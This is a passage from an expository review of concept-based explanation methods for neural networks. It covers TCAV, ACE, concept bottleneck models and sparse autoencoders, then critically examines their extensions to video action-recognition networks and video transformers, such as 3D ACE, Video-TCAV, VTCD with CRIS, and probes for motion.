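# Concept-based explanation of video, audio and text networks

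## What concept-based explanation is and how it works on images

Concept-based explanation is a family of methods for interpreting neural networks using concepts that people already have words for. A network that classifies photographs computes with pixel values and thousands of internal numbers that have no names, but someone who asks why it labelled a photograph "zebra" would like an answer such as "because of the stripes". The methods look for a pattern in the internal numbers that corresponds to stripes, then test whether the network's output for "zebra" depends on that pattern. Most date from 2017 or later, and researchers developed them almost entirely on networks that classify single images.

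An older way to explain a classifier is the heatmap, or saliency map, which colours each pixel by how strongly the output reacts to it. A heatmap shows where the decisive pixels are, but not what the network recognised there. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, give the example of a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a standard image classifier labelled "shovel". The heatmap only marked a region, while their concept-based analysis traced the label to two patterns. They interpreted these as "dirt", which is common in pictures of shovels, and "ski pants", which people wear when they clear snow from a driveway.

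A heatmap also explains only one picture, so anyone who wants to know how a network recognises zebras in general has to look through many maps and generalise by eye. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested how well people do this. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see whether each network had relied on the caption or on the rest of the image. Fifty online workers looked at heatmaps and rated how much the caption and the rest of the image had mattered. They picked the right one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The concept scores that Kim and colleagues computed for the same networks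 closely matched what the networks had relied on. The study tested only two kinds of heatmap on one artificial dataset, which is too little to judge heatmaps in general, but the result explains why researchers wanted another method.

### Activations, concepts and directions

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and outputs another. The numbers a layer outputs for a given input are its activations. If there are m of them, they define a point in an m-dimensional space called the layer's latent space. A direction in that space is a vector v of m numbers. The dot product of an activation point with v (the numbers multiplied pair by pair, then added) gives how far the point lies along v.

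*Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of more than thirty methods, defines a concept as a notion that natural language can describe and that someone can attach as a label to an input or part of it, such as "striped", "wheel" or "rainy". The concepts of most interest are those missing from the network's own outputs. A pedestrian detector, for instance, has no output for legs. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani et al., 2019) is less strict. It says a precise definition is hard to give and instead asks for three properties: an example of the concept is meaningful on its own, the examples resemble one another, and the concept is necessary for predicting the class correctly.

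A concept model is a simple function that predicts from a layer's activations whether, where or how strongly a concept is present. It has to be simple because a complicated function would need explaining too. Most concept models are linear, with one weight for each activation, and the weights form a direction in the space of activations.

A concept model that works well shows that the network's activations contain information about the concept, but not that the network uses it. This objection is familiar in language research, where such classifiers are called probes. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023), a survey, repeats it, noting that a probe may have found a mere correlation because it learns separately from the network. A second step therefore has to measure how the concept's direction affects the output.

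### Testing a chosen concept

Kim and colleagues supplied both steps in Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). The user collects examples of a concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of comparison inputs, usually random photographs. The user runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The classifier's boundary is flat, and the concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to it and points toward the concept examples.

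The method doesn't change the network, and the examples need not come from its training data. For the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures per concept, taken from an image search engine, to show that "arms" mattered more than the other concepts they tried. This agreed with an earlier observation that a network's generated image of a dumbbell included an arm.

For the second step, let f(x) be the activations for an input x, and let h be the remainder of the network, which turns those activations into a score for the class. The sensitivity of the class score to the concept is

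S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h gives the rate at which the class score changes with each activation. Its dot product with v, S(x), is the rate at which the score changes as the activations move in the direction of the concept. If S(x) is positive for a picture of a zebra, moving the activations slightly toward "striped" would raise the zebra score.

The TCAV score sums this up for a whole class:

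TCAV score = (number of inputs of the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of inputs of the class)

Suppose a layer has just two activations, the CAV for "striped" is v = (0.6, 0.8), and the class contains five pictures.

| Picture | Gradient of the class score | Product with v | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 1.0 | yes |
| 2 | (0.2, -0.1) | 0.04 | yes |
| 3 | (-1, 0.5) | -0.2 | no |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.8 | yes |
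| 5 | (0.5, 0) | 0.3 | yes |

Four of the five products are positive, so the score is 0.8. The second picture, with a product of 0.04, counts as much as the first, with 1.0. If the second picture's gradient had been (0.2, -0.2), its product would have been -0.04 and the score 0.6, although hardly anything about the network would have changed. Similarly, a concept with a tiny but always positive influence gets a perfect score. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that one could use the size of the products as well as their sign. Schwalbe describes a later measure that does this by taking the mean sensitivity, weighting it by how well the concept model fits, and dividing by the spread.

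A linear classifier will find some boundary between any two sets of pictures, so even a set of unrelated photographs yields a CAV and a score. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random comparison pictures, and use a t-test to check whether the scores differ from 0.5. *Explainability of Deep Learning-Based Plant Disease Classifiers Through Automated Concept Identification* (2024) describes a companion check with random CAVs, for which both the "concept" set and the comparison set are randomly chosen images. Scores from random CAVs average 0.5 because the two sets are interchangeable, and swapping them reverses the vector, which flips the sign of every product and turns a score of 0.9 into 0.1. Any single random CAV may still score near 0 or 1, so one run can't show that a concept matters to the network.

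On real classifiers, the test rejected the concept "dotted" at one layer where it had scored high for zebras. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" always ranked first for that class. One less comfortable result was that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the network on gender. A concept that passes the test has a stable score but may not matter much, because with 500 runs even a score only slightly off 0.5 can pass.

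The method also has weaknesses that come from its use of gradients and a linear classifier. Gradients in large vision networks are noisy, and Fel and colleagues argue that the noise in S(x) grows with the distance between the chosen layer and the output. Schwalbe adds that a linear classifier's boundary can depend on a few examples, which makes training unstable. The method is still in use. *FastCAV* (2025) replaces the linear classifier with a faster computation and reports similar explanations.

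### Finding concepts nobody has asked about

TCAV tests only the concepts that a user thinks of, so it will miss any others the network may rely on. Concept discovery starts by finding recurring patterns in the activations, which are named afterwards.

ACE, a method by Ghorbani and colleagues, starts from pictures of one class (50 were enough in their experiments) and divides each picture three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. The larger segments tend to contain whole objects, while the smaller ones tend to contain textures. ACE enlarges every segment to the network's input size, records the network's activations for it, and clusters segments with similar activations. After removing outliers, it treats each cluster as a set of examples of one concept and computes that concept's TCAV score.

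The method rated the tyres and the police logo as important for police vans, but not the asphalt. The most important concept for basketball was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of 50 training pictures of basketball. People could also make sense of the clusters. When 30 participants saw six segments, including one from another cluster, they picked out the odd one 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts that humans had labelled by hand. They agreed less on names. On average, 56% chose the most common word for a cluster or a synonym of it.

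In another experiment with ACE, Ghorbani and colleagues pasted segments of a class's four top concepts at random places on a blank canvas. For 20 of the 100 classes, the image classifier assigned more than 80% of these collages to the right class. Arrangement seems to have little effect on how such a network classifies images, at least for those classes, so an explanation method that ignores it loses correspondingly little.

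Clustering puts each segment in exactly one group, even if it shows both grass and a wheel. Factorisation allows mixtures. Fel and colleagues take random crops from pictures that the network assigned to a class, and write their activations as a table A with one row per crop. They then look for two smaller tables with

A ≈ U Wᵀ, where all entries of U and W are zero or more

Each column of W is a direction that serves as a concept, and each row of U gives the amount of every concept in one crop. A program finds U and W by minimising the squared difference between A and U Wᵀ. Because their entries cannot be negative, concepts never cancel each other, which tends to give parts that people recognise. This restriction also requires activations that are never negative, as in networks that set negative values to zero. Fel and colleagues judge each concept's importance without gradients, by measuring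 how much of the variation in the output comes from varying the concept's amount.

In their tests, people who saw these explanations became better at predicting the network's output in two of three scenarios. A discovered pattern may not mean anything to a person, and someone still has to look at the examples and name it.

### Concepts at a position, and concepts built in

The vectors so far describe a whole picture or a whole crop. To say where in a picture a concept sits, one needs a concept model that works position by position. Convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s, lend themselves to this, because each of their filters slides over the picture and leaves a grid of activations in which every cell corresponds to a place in the image. Earlier work had matched single filters to concepts. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, instead learn a weight w for every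 filter in a layer, and apply the same weights at each position:

M = σ( Σₖ wₖ · [Aₖ > Tₖ] )

The bracket equals 1 where the activation A of filter k exceeds a high threshold T, and 0 elsewhere. The function σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1, and the method marks the concept as present wherever M is above one half. Training requires images in which someone has outlined the concept. Fong and Vedaldi had these for 682 concepts in BRODEN, a collection of over 60,000 labelled images.

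On average, combinations of filters did better than the best single filter, and for some colours they did up to four times better. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, outlining worked best with about 8 filters for materials and object parts, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. Concepts are therefore spread over several filters, which is the main reason for working with directions. Net2Vec later had serious problems on larger networks.

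All these methods come after training and take the network as it is. A concept bottleneck model has its concepts from the start. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, build the network in two parts,

prediction = f(g(x))

where g turns the input into values for a fixed list of named concepts and f sees nothing except those values. The two parts can learn separately or one after the other. They can also learn together, with a training loss that adds the errors on the concepts, multiplied by a weight λ, to the error on the final answer.

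Using concepts reduced accuracy only slightly or not at all. On knee X-rays, with ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, the jointly trained model had an error of 0.418 on the severity grade, against 0.441 for an ordinary network. On pictures of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour, it misclassified 19.9%, against 17.5% for the ordinary network. The advantage is that a user can correct individual concepts. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that one value, and the grade changes accordingly.

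The labels are the weak point, because every training picture needs a value for each concept. For the birds, Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give all members of a species the same attributes, regardless of what each photograph showed. Critics have also found leakage, where the concept values carry extra information that helps the final prediction but is unrelated to the concepts' names, so the explanation is partly false even though it reads well.

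### Transformers and sparse autoencoders

Much of the work on video, sound and language concerns another design, the transformer. It splits its input into tokens, such as pieces of words, patches of an image or short stretches of sound, and represents each token as a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds a weighted mixture of information from other tokens to each token's vector. The network computes the weights from the vectors. A small network then processes each token separately.

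After a few layers, the vector for a patch that shows a dog's ear can hold information from anywhere in the picture. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, point out that activations then no longer correspond directly to image positions, and nearly all methods for concepts within an image rely on that correspondence. They name the sparse autoencoder, which researchers had until then used mainly on language models, as one of the possible ways around this.

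A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector a as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In its basic form it computes

z = ReLU(E a + b) and â = D z + d

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The columns of D are the directions, and the entries of z are the amounts of each direction in the activation. Training makes the reconstruction â resemble a and penalises the size of the entries of z, so that most of them are zero for any one input. This resembles factorisation, except that the dictionary usually has many more directions than the layer has activations, while a factorisation has far fewer. Like the other discovery methods, it doesn't name the directions it finds. People, or now often a language model, look at the inputs for which an entry of z is large and propose a description.

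### What still images make easy

*Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023), a survey of work up to July 2023, notes that concept-based methods generally handle images. This is partly because the field began with image classifiers, but the procedures also implicitly depend on properties of still images.

ACE's first step depends on being able to cut an object out of an image. A wheel, for example, fills one region of a photograph, so a program can cut that region out and show it to the network by itself. The program has to fill the area around the segment with a uniform value, which creates artefacts, and Fel and colleagues switched to rectangular crops to avoid them. A recording of an orchestra has no outlines to cut along, because instruments such as the violin and the oboe sound at the same time and share many frequencies.

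The fixed input size also helps. ACE stretches each segment to that size whatever its proportions, which Ghorbani and colleagues say suits classifiers that tolerate changes of scale and shape. A stretched wheel still looks like a wheel, but a sound played at half speed drops in pitch, a slowed film shows a different movement, and a word can't be stretched at all.

Example images are also easy to collect. A search engine can find thirty pictures of arms in a few minutes, and random photographs will do for comparison. Denser labels take more work, and Schwalbe counts the labelling effort among the problems common to all supervised methods, including those for images. But a video concept such as "moving to the left" requires clips that contain the movement and comparison clips that resemble them in everything else, or the CAV may pick out the background.

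Finally, "striped" is visible at one place and in one instant. Net2Vec can classify each position as striped or not because the position and its surroundings provide enough information to decide. By contrast, a fall spans several video frames, and the pattern of "the more, the better" depends on how separated words relate to each other.

### The question Schwalbe left open

Kim and colleagues named audio, video and sequences as future work for TCAV. Five years later, Schwalbe listed concept analysis beyond standard tasks on single frames among the field's open challenges, giving as examples the processing of video, and of audio or text with transformers. She could only guess that the concepts for text and audio might be emotions, single words or typical sentence constructions. She also observed that the networks in the literature were usually much smaller than those required for applications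 such as perception for automated driving. Only two of the methods in her review dealt with a task as complex as object detection.

In 2024 Lee and colleagues, including Schwalbe, still found very little research on video, and the first attempts based on TCAV looked for objects rather than movements. A method can run on video and still find only objects, such as wheels and jerseys, that it would also find in a photograph. To meet Schwalbe's challenge, it has to find concepts characteristic of the medium, such as a movement, a musical style or a grammatical pattern, and show that the network's output depends on them. It also has to do this in networks as large as the ones people use.

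## Recurring regions of video in action-recognition networks

Action recognition is the video counterpart of image classification. A network receives a short clip and picks one label from a list, such as "playing tennis" or "cooking sausages". Because the network still outputs a score for each class, researchers could reuse much of TCAV and ACE unchanged. But they lacked a supply of concept examples, since a video can be divided in far more ways than a photograph.

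A voxel is one pixel in one frame of a video. *LIBSVX* (2015), a software library and benchmark for dividing up videos, defines supervoxels as groups of voxels that don't overlap and together fill the whole video. A useful supervoxel might cover a swinging arm across a dozen frames. Finding supervoxels takes a lot of computation because a video has an order of magnitude more pixels than an image.

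In *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks*, Tran, Bourdev and colleagues (2014) used convolutional filters that slide through time as well as across the picture. They found that filters covering three by three pixels in three successive frames gave one of the best designs. Such a filter can respond to changes from one frame to the next, but if its weights are the same for all three frames, it just averages them.

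### Clustering space-time regions

Ji, Wang and Kato (2023), in *Spatial-temporal Concept based Explanation of 3D ConvNets*, extended ACE to 3D convolutional networks with a procedure that closely follows the original. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2022) had presented the idea as 3D ACE in a short paper with the same title.

Ji and colleagues start with 200 training clips of one class and divide each clip three times, into 15, 50 and 80 supervoxels. They use SLIC, which groups neighbouring voxels that look alike and treats time as a third dimension alongside height and width. If two supervoxels in a clip largely overlap, they discard one. They scale the rest to the network's input size, fill the empty area with flat grey, and record the activations near the network's output. Finally, they cluster the class's supervoxels into 25 groups and keep the 40 nearest to the centre of each group.

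These 40 are the examples of one concept, and random clips from an unrelated dataset are the comparison inputs. The concept's importance is its TCAV score.

Cutting 200 clips into 145 pieces each produces 29,000 regions per class before the method removes duplicates, and the network has to process each region separately. ACE, with 50 pictures per class, had 7,250. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their method will take a long time on large datasets. They tested it on ten randomly chosen classes of Kinetics-700, a video collection covering 700 kinds of human action, using 6,846 clips for training and 480 for testing. They also used KTH, an older set of 2,391 low-resolution clips in which people walk, jog, run, box, wave or clap. The networks were C3D, R3D and I3D, three standard designs that take 16 successive frames of 112 by 112 pixels as input.

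To check the importance scores, Ji and colleagues divided each test clip into supervoxels and assigned each one to the nearest concept. They then blanked out the concepts one by one and measured how many clips the network still classified correctly. If the scores are right, accuracy should fall fastest when the highest-scoring concepts are removed first. The table gives the accuracy in per cent after five concepts were removed.

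| Network and data | Intact clips | Without the five highest-scoring | Without five random ones | Without the five lowest-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, Kinetics | 79.6 | 43.5 | 45.0 | 47.7 |
| R3D, Kinetics | 75.6 | 24.4 | 28.1 | 28.1 |
| I3D, Kinetics | 85.6 | 41.9 | 44.0 | 46.3 |
| C3D, KTH | 91.3 | 70.5 | 74.7 | 81.2 |
| C3D, KTH, fewer and larger concepts | 91.3 | 59.7 | 69.2 | 71.7 |

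The order is as predicted, but the differences on Kinetics are small. C3D loses 36 points of accuracy without its five most important concepts and 32 without its five least important ones, so most of the damage comes from blanking out parts of the clip, regardless of their importance. Removing the highest-scoring concepts instead of random ones makes C3D misclassify seven more of the 480 test clips, I3D ten more and R3D eighteen more. Ji and colleagues emphasise that R3D keeps only about 30% of its accuracy without its top five concepts, but it keeps only 37% without five random ones. They report no control for concept size, although removing a concept that fills half the frame will do more damage than removing one that fills a corner.

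The reverse experiment, adding concepts one at a time to a blank clip, gave a similar result. I3D reached 61.9% with the five top concepts, compared with 56.7% with five random ones. With only one concept, however, the top-ranked concept gave 23.3%, lower than a random one (25.8%) or the lowest-ranked one (25.4%). The scores seem to contain some information about which concepts the network depends on, but not enough to trust the rank of any single concept.

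The scores performed better on KTH, especially after Ji and colleagues switched to fewer and larger concepts. KTH clips show one person against a large blank background, and the most important regions were mostly on the body. A score can therefore perform well on KTH by separating the person from the background, which is much easier than distinguishing one movement from another.

Ji and colleagues wanted to know which objects or motions matter for a class. For "bending back", the two concepts with the highest scores in C3D, 0.94 and 0.89, covered body parts and the bending itself, while the lowest, at about 0.25, lay in the background. But the concepts they name elsewhere are "hand", "sausages", "grass" and "watch", all of which a photograph could show. The supervoxel of a hand contains the hand's movement, but also its shape and colour in every frame, and the activations may reflect only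 shape and colour. Even "bending" could be a posture recognisable from a single frame. Ji and colleagues didn't try freezing the clips or shuffling their frames, which would have helped to show whether the network used motion or only appearance. They also chose the names by looking at the clusters, without a test like the one in which Ghorbani and colleagues asked people to spot the segment that didn't belong.

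### A moving racket and a frozen one

In *Exploring Explainability in Video Action Recognition*, Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2024) instead chose the concepts beforehand. They pointed out that picking something up and putting it down can consist of the same frames in opposite order, so an explanation that treats frames as separate pictures can't distinguish the two actions. They also showed a heatmap for "playing tennis" that highlighted the court but not the players.

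Saha and colleagues' method, Video-TCAV, is TCAV with video clips as concept examples. The main difficulty was obtaining the clips. They ran YOLO-v7, which draws boxes around 80 kinds of object, on videos of people playing tennis, and used its boxes for people, rackets and balls. For a static concept, they cut the object out of one frame and repeated the picture to make a video. For a moving concept, they cut the same object out of successive frames. Because the box changes size between frames, they made every frame the size of the largest box and centered the smaller cut-outs with padding. They checked every clip by hand because YOLO-v7 makes mistakes, and ended up with 25 to 30 clips per concept.

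The network was a Video Swin Transformer trained on Kinetics-400, with activations recorded at three layers. The analysis used a variant of TCAV that compares several concepts at once. For each concept, a linear classifier separates its examples from those of all the other concepts in the group, which reduces confusion between concepts that tend to occur together. One concept in the group was a random concept, a mixture of clips from the whole collection that included scenes of dining and dancing.

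The static concepts were hard to distinguish from the random one, especially in the earlier layers, and the random concept still had some importance in the last layer. The moving concepts were easier to distinguish from the random one, increasingly so in deeper layers, and in the last layer the random concept had almost no importance beside them. Saha and colleagues then compared the static and moving versions of the same concept directly. The moving version was more important in most layers, and in the last layer it was the only one with any importance. A significance test with ten further random sets confirmed that the moving concepts' scores were stable.

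There is a simpler explanation for this result than that the network uses movement. Few training videos would have consisted of a single repeated picture. A classifier that separates frozen clips from moving ones may therefore find a direction that represents ordinary video in general, and a step in that direction could raise the score for tennis as well as for dancing. Ruling this out would require comparing the moving racket with a racket that moves in some other way, or with the same frames in a different order.

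Another problem is that the cropping removes the object's path across the picture, because Saha and colleagues centre the object in each frame. A ball that flies over the net stays in the middle of the clip while the background changes around it. Only movement within the box remains, such as the swing of a player's arm. The moving clips of a "person playing tennis" also come from videos of the class that the concept is meant to explain, so it isn't surprising that they raise the score for tennis.

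Saha and colleagues call their results preliminary. They tested one class on one network, with 30 videos. Their method depends on an object detector with 80 categories, which can supply clips of a moving racket but has no category for a backhand. They suggest that video generators could one day remove this dependence by producing concept clips from written descriptions.

### Regions from the network's own activations

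Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024) returned to concept discovery in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, but changed nearly every step. Their method, Video Transformer Concept Discovery (VTCD), looks for concepts in each attention head. A transformer layer runs several attention mechanisms, called heads, side by side. Each head has its own weights and can gather different information from the other tokens.

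Ji and colleagues cut up the video before passing it to the network. Kowal and colleagues argue that regions of similar colour may not match anything the network represents, and that a video has too many possible regions to try them all. They therefore run the intact clip through the network first and apply SLIC to the activations in each head. SLIC groups tokens that are close together in space and time and have similar activations. The resulting connected regions, called tubelets, can extend over many frames. Each tubelet's vector is the average of the activations inside it.

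This also reduces computation, because the network processes each clip once, however many regions it has, instead of processing each region separately on a grey background. Kowal and colleagues use 30 clips, with 12 regions per clip in each head.

The next step is to cluster the tubelets across clips. The factorisation that Fel and colleagues used for images doesn't work here, because the activations of a transformer can be negative. Kowal and colleagues use a relative of it, convex non-negative matrix factorisation. If T is the table of tubelet vectors, it finds tables G and C with

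T ≈ T G C, where all entries of G and C are zero or more

The weights in G are nonnegative and add up to one, so T G consists of weighted averages of the tubelets. T may then contain negative numbers.

### Why random masking replaced single removal

One can measure a concept's importance by setting the activations in its regions to zero and seeing how much worse the network performs. This works well for convolutional networks, but zeroing activations has little effect in a transformer because other heads often hold similar information and make up for the loss. An ordinary gradient has the same weakness, since it measures the effect of a tiny change while everything else stays in place.

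Kowal and colleagues instead mask a large random selection of concepts at once, across all layers and heads, and repeat this thousands of times. They call the procedure Concept Randomized Importance Sampling (CRIS). With K random selections, the importance of concept i is

sᵢ = (1/K) Σₖ (performance of the intact network − performance under selection k) · [concept i is in selection k]

where the last bracket equals 1 if the concept was among those masked and 0 otherwise.

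Masking random selections of concepts can reveal importance that masking one concept at a time misses. Suppose concepts A and B both follow a falling ball, C covers an irrelevant corner of the picture, and the network answers correctly as long as A or B is intact. Masking any one concept changes nothing, so all three get an importance of zero. If each concept instead has an even chance of being masked, there are eight equally likely selections, and the network fails on the two that contain both A and B. A concept's score is the fraction of the eight selections that include it and make the network fail, so A and B each score 2/8, or 0.25, and C scores 1/8, or 0.125.

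The ranking is now correct, but C still has a positive score because failures caused by A and B also count towards it. CRIS is therefore better suited to ranking concepts than to measuring what each contributes alone. It also accounts for much of the computation. Kowal and colleagues needed 4,000 random selections for most networks and 8,000 for one.

One of the main networks was TCOW, which receives the outline of an object in the first frame and has to track it, even when it disappears into a container. It was trained on synthetic videos of objects placed and moving at random. The other was VideoMAE, trained to classify clips from Something-Something, a dataset of over 220,000 short videos of people handling objects. The labels have the form "dropping something into something", so a classifier has to recognise what happens, not just identify the object.

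For both networks, Kowal and colleagues removed concepts in order of importance and recorded how performance changed. They compared VTCD with the random crops common in image methods, and scored the crops either by single removal or by CRIS. The table summarises the remaining performance.

| Network | Method | Most important first (lower is better) | Least important first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
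| TCOW | Crops, single removal | 0.174 | 0.274 |
| TCOW | Crops, CRIS | 0.166 | 0.284 |
| TCOW | VTCD | 0.102 | 0.288 |
| VideoMAE | Crops, single removal | 0.240 | 0.300 |
| VideoMAE | Crops, CRIS | 0.157 | 0.607 |
| VideoMAE | VTCD | 0.094 | 0.625 |

CRIS helped VideoMAE a great deal but TCOW very little, and nearly all of the improvement in TCOW came from the new regions. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients over many steps, ranked concepts about as well as CRIS in TCOW but much worse in VideoMAE. The case for random masking is therefore strong for VideoMAE, the action classifier, but rather weak for TCOW, the tracker. In both networks, CRIS did far better than a random order, a clearer result than Ji and colleagues had on Kinetics.

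### What the concepts look like

For "dropping something into something", the most important concept in VideoMAE covered the object until the hand let go of it, then both the object and its container. The next most important covered a ring-shaped region that included the container but not the object. Kowal and colleagues suggest that such concepts help the network distinguish dropping something into a container from dropping it behind or in front of one. In TCOW, the most important concept, from layer five, covered the target object and others that resembled it. The next, from layer nine, followed the target throughout the video but also covered some of the similar objects. Kowal and colleagues suggest that the network first identifies objects it might confuse with the target, then uses this information to track the target more accurately.

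The third most important concept in both networks was a tubelet that covered the same part of the picture in every frame, whatever happened there. It was unrelated to movement, and Kowal and colleagues interpret it as a frame of reference for position.

The same doubt applies to concepts that do follow something. A region can stay on a ball throughout a clip because the network encodes the ball's motion, or because it detects something round and red in each frame. TCOW allowed a partial check because its synthetic videos come with the true outlines of all objects. Kowal and colleagues measured the overlap between concepts and objects as the shared area divided by the combined area. The best concept for containers reached 73.8%, compared with 43.3% for random crops and 78.2% for the finished network. They describe the concept's result as up to 94% of the network's performance. For the target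 object, which TCOW has to track, the best concept reached 19.2%, about half of the network's 36.8%. Both concepts were selected as the best matches by comparing all the concepts found with the true outlines. The check confirms that some concepts coincide with objects, but it doesn't establish how the network follows them.

A group at Kyung Hee University in South Korea has since raised this objection to all three methods. In *PCBEAR*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that a highlighted region may show the lower body without conveying that it is stretching. In *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) could not tell from the VTCD regions for a baseball swing whether the network relied on the twist of the torso, the player's jersey or the field. In *TraCE*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) add that the discovered concepts are not labelled as movements,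 objects or scenes. All three papers propose rival methods, but the third-ranked concept in VTCD's own results supports their point.

Their complaint that these methods need a compute-intensive optimisation for every explanation is less convincing. Ji and colleagues compute their clusters once per class, and a CAV for a moving racket can be reused for every tennis video. A new clip still needs its own segmentation, but it doesn't need new concepts.

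Even a single token can span more than one frame, which makes it hard to say what counts as static. In VideoMAE, each token covers 16 by 16 pixels in two successive frames. *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test* (2026) discusses this problem.

### Concepts shared between networks

Kowal and colleagues also tested whether networks with different training learn the same concepts. They compared four networks: TCOW, the VideoMAE classifier, a version of VideoMAE trained without labels, and InternVideo, which was trained to match videos and images with text. They ran all four on two classes, "rolling something across a flat surface" and "dropping something behind something". They then took the most important 15% of concepts from each network and looked for sets of four, one per network, that covered the same regions of the same clips.

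They found 40 such sets with an average overlap of 17.1%, compared with 0.6% for all possible sets, and take the difference as a sign that the matches are significant. However, they had already discarded every set with an overlap of 15% or less, so the average had to exceed 15%, and it did so only slightly. They don't report how many sets pass the same threshold when the regions are random, which would be a better comparison. Overlap also shows only that four concepts occupy the same place at the same time. One network could encode the colour of a rolling ball and another its speed.

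The comparison by layer relies on inspection, but the pattern is consistent. In early layers, all four networks divided the clip into blocks by position and time, mostly regardless of content. In the middle layers, they had concepts that followed single objects. All except TCOW, which was trained only on synthetic scenes, also had concepts for hands.

Concepts in deep layers were related to events, except in InternVideo, which had learned mostly from still images. Three networks picked out a container before anything had fallen into it, and two followed an object in the hand up to the moment of release. Even the version of VideoMAE trained without labels had such concepts, so they can develop without the names of actions. These event-related concepts are the most promising candidates for concepts specific to video. A network that picks out a container before the drop may be predicting what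 will happen, or it may only be responding to open, hollow objects near a hand, which are present in the first frame.

The most important layers differ between networks. In VideoMAE, the most important concepts were in layer six and the last layer, twelve. In TCOW, a tracker, layer three was by far the most important and the last layer was the least. Kowal and colleagues find this plausible, since tracking depends mainly on positions and objects, while naming an action requires finer distinctions in the network's final layers.

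The object concepts were tested on DAVIS'16, a benchmark of real videos in which a program has to outline a moving object in every frame. The heads whose concepts best matched the correct outlines in the training videos were then applied to new videos. In three networks that had never trained on this task, the resulting regions overlapped with the correct outlines by between 43% and 46%. Sharpening these coarse regions with SAM, a separate program for outlining objects, raised the overlap to between 67% and 68%. The heads evidently contain usable information about where an object is, though SAM accounts for much of the final precision.

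The method is likely to miss concepts without a compact shape entirely. SLIC favours connected, compact regions, which Kowal and colleagues name as a limitation. A camera pan, for example, changes the whole picture at once, so the movement doesn't belong to any one region. They also had to set the degree of compactness by hand for each network.

### Removing a third of the heads

VTCD's most quoted result comes from a practical use of the method, pruning VideoMAE. Kowal and colleagues took the six Something-Something classes in which something spills, overflows or falls out of a container. They used CRIS to rank the model's heads on the training clips, removed the lowest-ranking ones and measured accuracy on clips not used in the ranking.

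| Heads removed | Accuracy | Operations (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 180.5 |
| 33% | 41.4% | 121.5 |
| 50% | 37.8% | 91.1 |

Removing a third of the heads raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points and cut computation by 33%. The network was still slightly better than the original with half of them removed. This shows that the network can do without many of its heads for these six classes, and that a ranking from one set of clips holds for another.

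The experiment is weak evidence about the concepts. It removed whole heads, and CRIS can rank heads without anyone finding or naming the concepts in them. Kowal and colleagues also don't report the effect of removing a random third of the heads. Earlier research on language transformers, which they cite, found that a small number of heads is enough for similar performance, so some of the result may have little to do with the ranking.

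Kowal and colleagues believe that pruning improves accuracy on videos of spills by removing irrelevant information and making the predictions more robust. But if the lost heads supported competing labels, the network would predict "spilling" more readily, which would raise accuracy on videos of spills and lower it on all others. They don't report accuracy for the other classes, so one can't tell which explanation is right.

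The removal curves are better evidence because Kowal and colleagues masked the concepts themselves, averaged over ten random classes and included a random removal order for comparison. Accuracy on the chosen class also rose in this test, even with up to 70% of the least important concepts removed, and it fell quickly when the most important ones were removed first. The network clearly depends on what is in those regions, but masking a region can't show whether it depends on the ball's fall, shape or position, since masking removes all three together.

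## Telling movement from appearance in video transformers

When a ball rolls to the left, it is a little further left in each frame. A network could represent this with a feature for leftward movement, or with only features for "ball at x" and "ball just left of x" that become active one after the other. An object can't move without changing how the frames look, so apparent signs of movement in a network's activations may only reflect changing positions. Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich call this the coupling problem in *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test*. They call a feature temporal if its value depends on more than one frame, and static if a single frame determines it. Masking a region of the video, as Kowal and colleagues did, removes both kinds at once.

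Linear probes have the same problem. Suppose the ball starts near the middle of the picture in every test clip. Fast balls get closer to the edge than slow ones, so a probe can estimate speed by giving a high weight to features for "ball near the edge". The probe would then predict speed quite well even if the network had no feature for speed.

### Probes for speed and direction

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained probes on every layer of two kinds of video transformer. V-JEPA 2 learned by predicting an internal representation of the hidden parts of a video. VideoMAE-v2 learned by filling in the hidden pixels. The test clips showed a single ball rolling in a straight line. In 392 clips the ball moved at constant speed, with seven starting points for each combination of eight directions and seven speeds. In another 280 it accelerated.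 Most probes used activations averaged over all tokens in a clip.

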